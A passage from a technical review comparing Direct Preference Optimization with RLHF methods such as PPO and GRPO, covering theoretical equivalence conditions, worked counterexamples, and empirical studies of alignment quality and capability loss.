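*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPO's value network, or critic, requires extra computation and memory. DPO has no critic, but neither do GRPO and several other recent reinforcement learning algorithms, so DPO's advantage over them is smaller than over PPO.

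For each preference pair, DPO needs the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and the reference model, four in total. The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its two log-probabilities once and store them. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, this cuts peak memory by about 50%. The loss takes only a few lines of code.

DPO still needs suitable data. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe is to sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, have people label them, and use that model as the reference. If the pairs come from an existing dataset and the model that wrote them is unavailable, they first train a reference model to imitate the chosen responses. DPO also needs tuning. According to Lambert, it came out in May 2023, and people took until about the autumn to work out the right data and settings.

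DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning but less flexible. Reinforcement learning can use any reward, including a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct, whereas a person or program must turn the reward into preference pairs before DPO can use it. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it cannot correct new responses that the model would produce during training.

### When the two methods agree

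Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO optimises the shared objective in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had access to the classifier. If both methods had found the optimum, their results would have matched, so PPO must have fallen short of it in these runs. DPO can therefore optimise well, but the task was simple and the model small.

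Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, state the ideal case precisely. They assume unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that can express the true reward and a policy that can express the best distribution over responses. They then prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum. They also work out which method does better when one of the models is too limited, judging each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty:

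| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the case |

It is unclear which cell describes a real system. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model only 6 billion, which suggests the top right. But judging an answer may be easier than writing one, so a reward model could succeed where the policy cannot, which suggests the bottom left.

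*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of the bottom-left case. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are between the first and third responses. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the one with the highest reward.

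With $\beta = 1$ and the other comparisons too rare to affect the fit, DPO settles at $\theta = 1$. This lowers the probability of the best response from 33% to 9% and the average reward from 2 to 1.85. Because the labels are unlimited, RLHF can learn all three rewards from the rare comparisons. It moves $\theta$ to about −1, which raises the probability of the best response to 67% and the average reward to 2.42.

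Language models are much more flexible than this policy, but they still have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so training on one response always changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest reward that the policy can represent, and that "closest" depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. We cannot tell from the mathematics how large the resulting error is in a real model.

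With limited data, DPO and RLHF can perform differently even if both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. The error of DPO's reward estimate shrinks no faster than $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, whereas a reward model designed to use only a few features can achieve an error of roughly $k \log d / n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, and ignoring constants, RLHF would need about a hundredth as much data as DPO. The example favours RLHF by design, because the reward depends on few features and the reward model can exploit this.

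### Responses that the data never mention

A preference dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show why this matters with another three-response example. The reference model gives the first two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second:

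| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^{\beta})$. Any policy with $b = 0$ and $a > 0$ minimises it, wherever the remaining probability goes. The RLHF objective is more restrictive, because its best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor, so a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach by optimising a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached by PPO in this way.

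The example shows which policies minimise the loss, but gradient descent won't necessarily reach the bad ones. If a model had a separate adjustable score for each response, a DPO step on this pair would raise the first score, lower the second and leave the third unchanged. In a neural network, however, responses share parameters, so training can also raise the probability of responses outside the data. Xu and colleagues observed this in a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The next section covers their comparison on full-sized language models, where PPO did better than DPO.

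PPO can also have this problem, because real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model gives the third response one chance in a million, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model mistakenly scores that response 1.3 points above the first one, the best policy under the RLHF objective gives the two about equal probability. But PPO samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples, while DPO's loss uses only the responses in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same point about losses on pairs, which limit the ratio between two probabilities but not how far the policy as a whole moves from the reference model.

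Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the chosen response wins 100% of the recorded comparisons. Increasing the margin for such a pair always lowers the loss, however large the margin already is and whatever the value of $\beta$. A reward model fitted to the same labels has the same problem in theory, but *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts an argument by Azar and colleagues that, in practice, fitting a separate reward model has a moderating effect that DPO loses. DPO may then produce a policy that nearly always gives the same answer. Developers usually limit this by training for only a short time.

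### When the best policy prefers the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition, which earlier work had overlooked. The policy that is best under the RLHF objective must itself give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. From the formula for $\pi^*$, this happens only if

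$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) \;>\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}$$

The left side is the reward gap, and the right side is $\beta$ times the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected response. If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the KL penalty outweighs the reward gap.

Responses A and C from the earlier example show both outcomes. C's reward is 1 point higher, but A is 2.5 times as probable under the reference model, and $\log 2.5 = 0.92$. At $\beta = 1$ the condition holds, because $1 > 0.92$, and the best policy gives C a slightly higher probability than A (0.471 to 0.433). At $\beta = 2$ the right side is 1.83, so the condition fails. The best policy then gives C a probability of 0.326 and A 0.494, although people would choose C over A 73% of the time.

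Yang and colleagues conclude that in such cases RLHF and DPO have different objectives. RLHF stops at its compromise, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. They also describe how DPO can get stuck. A policy can reduce the loss by raising the probability of C while A remains more likely. The gradient's weight shrinks as the margin grows, and at $\beta = 2$ it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.14 by the time C is as likely as A.

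The condition correctly predicts when the best policy makes the rejected response more probable, but not when DPO and RLHF diverge. At $\beta = 2$, if people choose C over A 73% of the time, the DPO loss still reaches its minimum at a margin of exactly 1. That margin makes C 0.66 times as probable as A, the same ratio as under RLHF, so both methods favour the wrong response. This fits the theorem by Shi and colleagues, which assumes nothing about which response the reference model favours. To prove that their condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues treat the chosen response as the winner every time. With such labels, DPO pushes the margin up without limit even on pairs that satisfy the condition. The one-sided labels therefore cause the divergence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's algebra holds whether or not the condition is met, and that RLHF also ends up favouring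 the rejected response.

How often the condition fails matters for both methods. Yang and colleagues report violations in 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, but this figure calls for caution. A longer response usually has a lower total probability, because every token multiplies in another number below 1, so the reference model may assign the rejected response a higher probability merely because it is shorter. The reward scores also seem to be on the wrong scale. The average gap in their data works out at about 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry formula would mean that people chose the better response only 50.5% of the time. With larger gaps, fewer pairs would violate the condition.

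Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for preferring the chosen response outright:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

In the loss, this becomes an extra margin the policy must exceed, equal to $\gamma$ times the sum of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ and $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. These reciprocals are extremely large for a response of ordinary length, so a workable version presumably rescales the probabilities. Yang and colleagues also derive a stricter variant that requires the log-odds for the chosen response to be at least $\gamma$ on every pair, but they have not yet tested it.

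On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, CPO won 26.6% of comparisons and DPO 25.1%. The difference was much larger when the reference model was deliberately degraded by first training it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then won between 15.5% and 17.2%, and CPO between 24.3% and 27.6%. A poor reference model seems to make DPO perform worse, although these results do not show whether PPO would have performed better.

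### What the theory implies for capability

If the equivalence were exact, DPO and RLHF would produce the same model, with the same benchmark scores and alignment tax. When it is not exact, the theorems compare the methods by reward and KL divergence, and do not cover arithmetic, programming or factual knowledge.

The KL penalty is the only part of the objective shared by DPO and RLHF that could protect such abilities. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, even a much stronger penalty did not fully restore the lost scores. Adding a pretraining term worked better, but the standard DPO loss does not include one.

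DPO also applies the penalty less directly than PPO. It never measures the KL divergence during training, and $\beta$ acts only through the margins on the pairs in the dataset. Lambert describes the final distance from the reference model as static because the data and $\beta$ determine it in advance, whereas some reinforcement learning runs adjust the penalty during training. CPO is anchored to the reference model in the same way, but deliberately pushes the policy further from it on difficult pairs. CPO scored 35.1% on IFEval against DPO's 34.0%, but IFEval does not test knowledge or mathematics.

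The derivation therefore promises simpler training, but gives no reason to expect a smaller alignment tax.

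## Does DPO align models as well as RLHF?

DPO did better in the first experiments, but reinforcement learning did better in several studies in 2024. Later work attributes most of the difference to the responses the model trains on, and much less to the DPO loss.

### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, the film-review task described earlier, a 774-million-parameter model earned more reward with DPO than with PPO at every level of KL divergence. They trained DPO with four values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 5, and PPO with four targets for the KL divergence, and plotted reward against KL divergence every 100 steps. Only a sentiment classifier scored the answers, and it had also labelled the training pairs, so the result does not establish whether people would prefer DPO's answers.

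The summarisation task was a closer test of whether DPO aligns models as well as RLHF. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarise, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO 26%.

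People then compared the two models' summaries directly and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about 6 points, so DPO's lead is probably real but may be small. On the same comparison, GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries 54% of the time when told to judge both concision and coverage of the important points, but 47% when told to judge coverage alone. The 61% and 57% above come from the prompt that mentioned concision.

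For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the responses people had chosen in the test set. Of the methods that needed little compute to run, only DPO beat those responses. The experiment did not compare DPO with PPO directly, because the one public PPO model they tried did no better than Pythia before this training. As a rough substitute, they used "best of 128", in which the model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. DPO matched or beat this substitute.

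The evidence that DPO matches PPO on human preferences came mostly from one summarisation task. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned $\beta$ for that task, so DPO might have done better with more tuning. They describe extra tuning of PPO only for the film-review task, so it is unclear how good their PPO baseline was on other tasks.

### What happened when PPO was a stronger baseline

Xu and colleagues asked whether PPO did poorly in academic comparisons because researchers ran it badly. They found that PPO improved with larger batches, normalised estimates of how much better each response was than expected, and a reference model slowly updated towards the policy. These changes helped a lot with programming. On the easiest problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, basic PPO lowered the share that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. PPO with all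 three changes raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue the changes made little difference, and even basic PPO scored higher than DPO.

The dialogue test used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the same Anthropic data as the original DPO paper. Xu and colleagues also tried iterated DPO, in which the latest model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs before the next round. They scored answers with a reward model that none of the methods had trained on, and had GPT-4 compare 100 answers from each method with those of the SFT model:

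| Method | Reward | Wins over SFT | Losses to SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 | 16 |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 54 | 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 | 13 |

In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred PPO to ordinary DPO on 42 prompts and DPO on 30, with 28 ties, a split that could easily arise by chance. Human judges also favoured PPO, choosing it 45% of the time and DPO 29%. The methods differed more clearly in their reward scores, and iterated DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

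The safety results need more care. They come from SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their main comparison gives PPO a helpfulness score of 1.69 and DPO −2.86, where zero is the level of Beaver, the model that the dataset's creators released. But the two figures come from different training data. PPO trained on all the pairs, while the DPO model trained on a filtered set from which they had removed every pair with two safe responses, and with them every comparison about helpfulness. An appendix gives the results on matching data:

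| Training pairs | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO | Safe answers, DPO | Safe answers, PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | −1.62 | 1.69 | 71.8% | 99.5% |
| Without pairs where both are unsafe | 2.46 | 5.88 | 80.8% | 92.6% |
| Also without pairs where both are safe | −2.86 | −8.04 | 95.8% | 94.9% |

PPO still wins clearly on the first two sets. On the third it loses on both measures, because its reward model learned only about safety and the policy often refused to answer.

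DPO also depended more on its starting point. Its 71.8% rate of safe answers in the table came after extra SFT on safe responses from the same dataset. Without that step, the rate was only 55.4%, while PPO's was above 99% either way. DPO seems to need a reference model that already writes somewhat like the responses in the data.

The largest gap was in competitive programming. On CodeContest, the 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterated DPO lowered it to 3.2% and ordinary DPO to zero. The ordinary DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code, which suggests that training had broken down, so its score is a poor estimate of what DPO can do.

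DPO was the less carefully tuned method in this study. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes and three values of $\beta$, which made little difference, but kept the learning rate fixed. Mahadik and colleagues later showed that DPO's results vary widely over a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. The fixed learning rate might explain DPO's poor programming results, but it seems less likely to explain the safety results, where the gap on the full data was almost 28 points.

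### How much of the result depends on the algorithm

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, tried to separate the algorithm from everything else that changes between studies. They started from Tülu 2, an open SFT model with 13 billion parameters, and changed one component at a time. Their score is an average over six categories covering 11 benchmarks, on which the SFT model gets 56.8:

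| Change | Effect on the average score |
| --- | --- |
| From the worst to the best of 14 datasets, all with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| From DPO to PPO on the same data, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| From a 13- to a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with PPO | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| More mathematics and programming prompts, with the larger reward model | 62.8 to 62.4 |

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Part of the 9.5-point range comes from two datasets that made the models much less safe, both consisting of user votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. Without them, the range is still 4.8 points.

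PPO's lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant, but it did not come from better alignment. The differences between PPO and DPO in each category were:

| Category | PPO minus DPO |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Programming | +2.9 |

The differences between PPO and DPO in the three alignment categories cancel out almost exactly, so PPO's overall lead comes from reasoning and programming. PPO's safety gain comes from a single dataset, Chatbot Arena votes. After training on it, the DPO model scored 67.3 for safety and the PPO model 79.4, both well below the 91.8 they started from. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead on safety by an average of 0.2 points. PPO scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended chat, but the other tests of instruction following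 offset this.

Ivison and colleagues ran the fairest of the 2024 comparisons between DPO and PPO. They tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL penalty strengths and several batch sizes for PPO. They chose the settings in pilot runs on two of the five datasets, so neither method was tuned on the other three.

A stronger reward model helped PPO less than one might expect. When Ivison and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 answers and used a reward model to choose among them, the 13-billion-parameter reward model improved the average by 5.8 points and the 70-billion one by 10.3. When the same reward models guided PPO, the larger one's advantage nearly disappeared except on GSM8K, where it raised accuracy from 53% to 58%. The choice of prompts mattered mainly for narrow goals. PPO can train on prompts for which nobody has collected preferences, and training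 on GSM8K's own training questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on its test questions to 62%, from 46% for the SFT model.

### Why fresh responses help

PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its separate reward model and its use of new responses during training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of new responses by using the same loss for online and offline training. They chose IPO, a method related to DPO that pushes the margin on each pair towards a fixed target instead of always rewarding a larger one. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs, while the online version sampled new responses from the current policy at every step.

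They simulated human judgement with a "golden" preference model of 11 billion parameters, using it to label the training pairs and later to judge the results. They trained the offline policy directly on the labelled pairs. For the online policy, they first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label the new responses. Both approaches therefore began with the same preference information. The policies had 770 million parameters, and the tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

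On all four tasks, the online policy generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning cannot explain the difference, because it favoured the offline version. Tang and colleagues varied the offline version's learning rate, $\beta$ and training length and pooled the results, but ran the online version at one setting that earlier work had tuned for summarisation.

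They then tested several explanations. One was that the online policy sees a wider range of responses. To check this, they trained an offline policy on all the responses from an online run, in random order. This helped little, except on the chat task, where the offline policy came close to the online one. Using the same data in its original order would reproduce the online run exactly, so the order must matter. The model seems to learn most from responses it is currently likely to write. Mild shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses can be slightly out of date.

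Training on better responses did not close the gap either. An offline policy trained on pairs from the finished online model, which wrote much better answers, improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, presumably because they resembled what the policy would write at the start of training. This may help explain DPO's good results in 2023, since the film-review and summarisation pairs came from the SFT model or a similar one.

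The study also casts doubt on preference accuracy as a measure of alignment. Online policies wrote better answers than offline policies, even though they ranked only around 50% or fewer of the training pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. Kim and colleagues use preference accuracy to measure alignment gain, so a method that scores well on their measure won't necessarily win more comparisons.

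The gap narrowed only slowly as policy size increased to 3 and 11 billion parameters. These models are still small by current standards, and a simulated judge is more consistent than people.

### Fresh responses, better rewards or a better loss?

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended this test to DPO and GRPO on a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the same reward model scored the responses for every method. For DPO, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed the preference pair.

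What varied was how often the program updated the copy of the model that wrote the responses. In offline DPO, this copy stayed at its starting point. In online DPO, the program updated it after every training step, and in the "semi-online" versions, every 5 or 10 steps. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the answers, and the table gives both scores:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
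| Before training | 27.3 / 32.0 | 21.3 / 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 / 39.4 | 38.3 / 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 / 61.1 | 59.4 / 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 / 58.5 | 60.7 / 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 / 62.8 | 60.1 / 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 / 59.1 | 55.0 / 54.3 |

Offline and online DPO used the same loss and reward model, so the obvious explanation for the gap of 23 to 30 points between them on AlpacaEval 2 is that online DPO used fresh responses. Online DPO and GRPO both used fresh responses and differed mainly in the loss. Online DPO did better on three of the four scores and GRPO on the fourth. The loss therefore seems to matter much less than using fresh responses, and GRPO's reinforcement learning loss wasn't consistently better.

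Results were similar on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers. Accuracy on Math500 rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.7% with online DPO and 58.1% with GRPO. It still reached 58.9% when the model that wrote the responses was updated only once every 100 steps. Updating it less often makes online training more efficient, because many machines can generate a large batch of responses in parallel while the model trains.

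These results seem to conflict with the failure of iterated DPO on programming, where tests also gave an almost perfect signal. The conflict may come from how the researchers handled problems the model could not solve. Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues skipped the problem. The programming runs therefore still included many responses that the model was unlikely to write. None of the researchers tested this explanation.

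The evidence that a better reward signal helps is weaker. Tang and colleagues found that a separate preference model classified pairs more accurately than a policy trained offline, and in their setup this gave the online version better labels for new responses. But the offline policy's accuracy as a classifier hardly predicted the quality of its writing, and the much larger reward model that Ivison and colleagues tried added only 0.6 points. The reward model may matter mostly because it can label new responses throughout training, which people would otherwise have to do.

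Changing the loss while training on the same fixed data has had small or moderate effects. Yang and colleagues' modified loss, CPO, beat DPO by 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2 without the length correction and by 3.7 on Arena-Hard. Li's controlled study of 19 variants found none significantly better than DPO on arithmetic. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the model to imitate the better response in each pair, the gap between online and offline training persisted on most tasks.

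Outperforming PPO does not mean outperforming RLHF in general, because reinforcement learning algorithms also differ from one another. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares several of them using rewards from an AI judge. It reports better harmlessness results for GRPO than for PPO. It also reports that online DPO needed many more passes over the data than the new method it proposes, so getting DPO to match reinforcement learning can remove much of the computational advantage that made DPO attractive.

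On current evidence, DPO trained once on old preference pairs usually gives worse chat answers than reinforcement learning, by anywhere from a few points to more than 20. In the most direct comparison, DPO trained on fresh or nearly fresh responses does about as well as GRPO. None of these experiments trained a policy with more than 34 billion parameters, and the best-controlled ones used much smaller policies.

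### Both methods fall short of the optimum

A comparison between DPO and PPO does not show how much better either could be. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the highest reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence. For the best policy $\pi^*$ from the RLHF objective, the gain in average reward over the reference model is exactly

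$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\Big(\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] + \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*]\Big)$$

The two divergences differ because each averages over a different model's responses. The formula holds in the earlier example with responses A, B and C. At $\beta = 1$, the average reward rises from 0.900 under the reference model to 1.375 under the best policy, a gain of 0.475. The two KL divergences, 0.232 and 0.243, add up to this gain.

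One can estimate the limit for a real model without any training. To do this, one samples many responses from the reference model, scores them, and gives each response with score $r$ a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which approximates sampling from the best policy. Repeating this for different values of $\beta$ traces the curve of reward against KL divergence.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this with a 1-billion-parameter model for summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model for safety. They ran DPO, PPO and GRPO over a wide range of settings and kept the best run of each. All three fell well below the limit at every KL divergence tested. So although DPO beat PPO in the original film-review plot, it may still have been far from the best possible result.

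The comparison is slightly unfair to DPO, because the limit is defined by the reward model that PPO and GRPO were trained to maximise, while DPO learned directly from preference pairs. Only best-of-N sampling, which replaced PPO in the dialogue experiment, came close to the limit. It needed up to almost 10,000 responses per prompt, which is far too expensive for a product. The result at least shows that neither method has achieved all that the RLHF objective allows.

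### Which method developers use now

Developers increasingly use DPO as one stage among several. Lambert, who worked on the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, reports that Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 both used DPO on written-out reasoning after SFT in 2025. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined DPO with a related loss in a single offline stage. Liquid AI trained its LFM2 models with a version of DPO on semi-online data, then finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. That order fits the experiments above, since DPO handles general preferences with little compute and reinforcement learning follows where a reliable reward exists.

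Lambert thinks DPO can lead to a solid model but "not to the best model". In his view, it works especially well when a model has learned from the outputs of many different teachers, and most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. He also thinks the base model and the data matter far more than which DPO variant is used, which is consistent with the large differences between datasets that Ivison and colleagues measured.

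The largest laboratories now rely more on reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026) describes how training changed in a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. In 2022 and 2023, the standard recipe was SFT, a reward model and PPO. Developers added more stages in 2024, including reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central in 2025. In 2026, several developers began training separate specialist models, then using all of them to teach a single final model on responses it writes itself. DPO remains an option within these recipes, alongside PPO and rejection sampling, which keeps only a model's best-scoring responses for further training.

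The talk also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Much of it goes to long tasks rather than to learning which of two chat answers people prefer. In one production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. DPO's fixed set of answer pairs is poorly suited to such tasks. The shift towards reinforcement learning is therefore only weak evidence that reinforcement learning matches human preferences better than DPO does.

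## How much capability do models lose under DPO?

Measured changes in capability after DPO range from clear gains to a loss of 30 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from what the preference pairs cover and how strongly training changes the model, and some comes from how a program scores the answers.

### Small changes outside the training task

Li compared training methods in about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the methods used the same code and evaluation, so that differences between them would come from the algorithms. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and SFT used the reference solutions to those problems.

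The comparison included DPO and three related methods, IPO, KTO and SimPO. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad, and SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of two responses without using a reference model. In the table, "general" is the average score on three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande (which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to).

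| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | General, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | General, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.16 | 59.30 | 75.82 | 68.93 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 59.08 | 76.42 | 68.82 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 59.24 | 83.85 | 68.72 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 59.26 | 81.35 | 69.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 59.44 | 80.21 | 68.71 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 59.01 | 85.82 | 68.38 |
| GRPO | 58.00 | 59.48 | not run | not run |

DPO lowered the average general score by 0.06 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.21 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, both too small to distinguish from no change. Among the trained models at 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K scores differ by up to 19.3 points, but general scores by only 0.47. At 7 billion, the gaps are 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.71 in general scores.

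These results show that DPO on a narrow set of problems can leave unrelated abilities almost intact. They provide little evidence about RLHF, because the experiments involved no human preferences and the only reinforcement learning was a form of GRPO on mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. The training was also gentle, with a low learning rate and three passes over 400 small batches. The general benchmarks only require the model to rank given options, so they could miss damage to its writing. Li did not test programming or instruction following.

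*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) found a similarly small change when using a variant of DPO to teach a model updated facts. The average over six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, fell by 0.008 points in the DPO stage, far less than the measurement error of 0.5. But half of the training data were general preference pairs, included to protect existing abilities, and the experiments do not separate the effect of these pairs from that of the method.

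### When the scoring rule decides the result

The ranking of the methods on GSM8K reverses between the two model sizes in the table. SimPO is the worst at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, while SFT falls from second to last. Only the 7-billion-parameter runs in the main comparison used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Li attributes the reversal to model size rather than LoRA, because LoRA and full training gave nearly the same results at 3 billion parameters.

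Format explains part of it. The scores above come from a strict rule that accepts an answer only in the expected format. A looser rule picks a number out of the text whatever the format, and gives a different picture:

| Method | 3B, strict | 3B, loose | 7B, strict | 7B, loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10.69 | 62.93 | 75.82 | not given |
| SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
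| DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

Under the loose rule, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is only slightly ahead of SFT. SimPO's win therefore depends on how the SimPO model formats its answers.

The results at 3 billion parameters are more worrying. On the task the model was trained for, DPO raised accuracy by almost 6 points under the strict rule but lowered it by 20 points under the loose rule. SFT lowered the loose score by nearly as much and SimPO by slightly more, so the DPO loss function is probably not the cause. These are single runs, and some of the fall may not be real, because the loose rule can pick the wrong number if a model keeps writing after its answer. Still, someone who saw only the strict score would think that training had simply improved the model.

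### Twenty versions of DPO

If the DPO loss itself caused a large alignment tax, changing the loss might reduce it. Li tested 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. None did significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The best alternative was ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary SFT and needs no reference model.

Li concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 point, compared with about 10 for the choice between broad types of training and about 50 for model size. The data don't rule out larger effects. Li states that five runs per version were enough to detect a difference of 1 point, but plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. With that much variation and the strict significance threshold, an ordinary power calculation puts the smallest detectable difference at about 7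 points, so ORPO's 4-point lead could easily be real.

A bug also made the program read the training data in the same order whatever the random seed, and for 12 of the 20 versions, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five of the methods in the main comparison, three times each, and their ranking did not change. Each version in the larger test used its published default settings, so some might do better with tuning.

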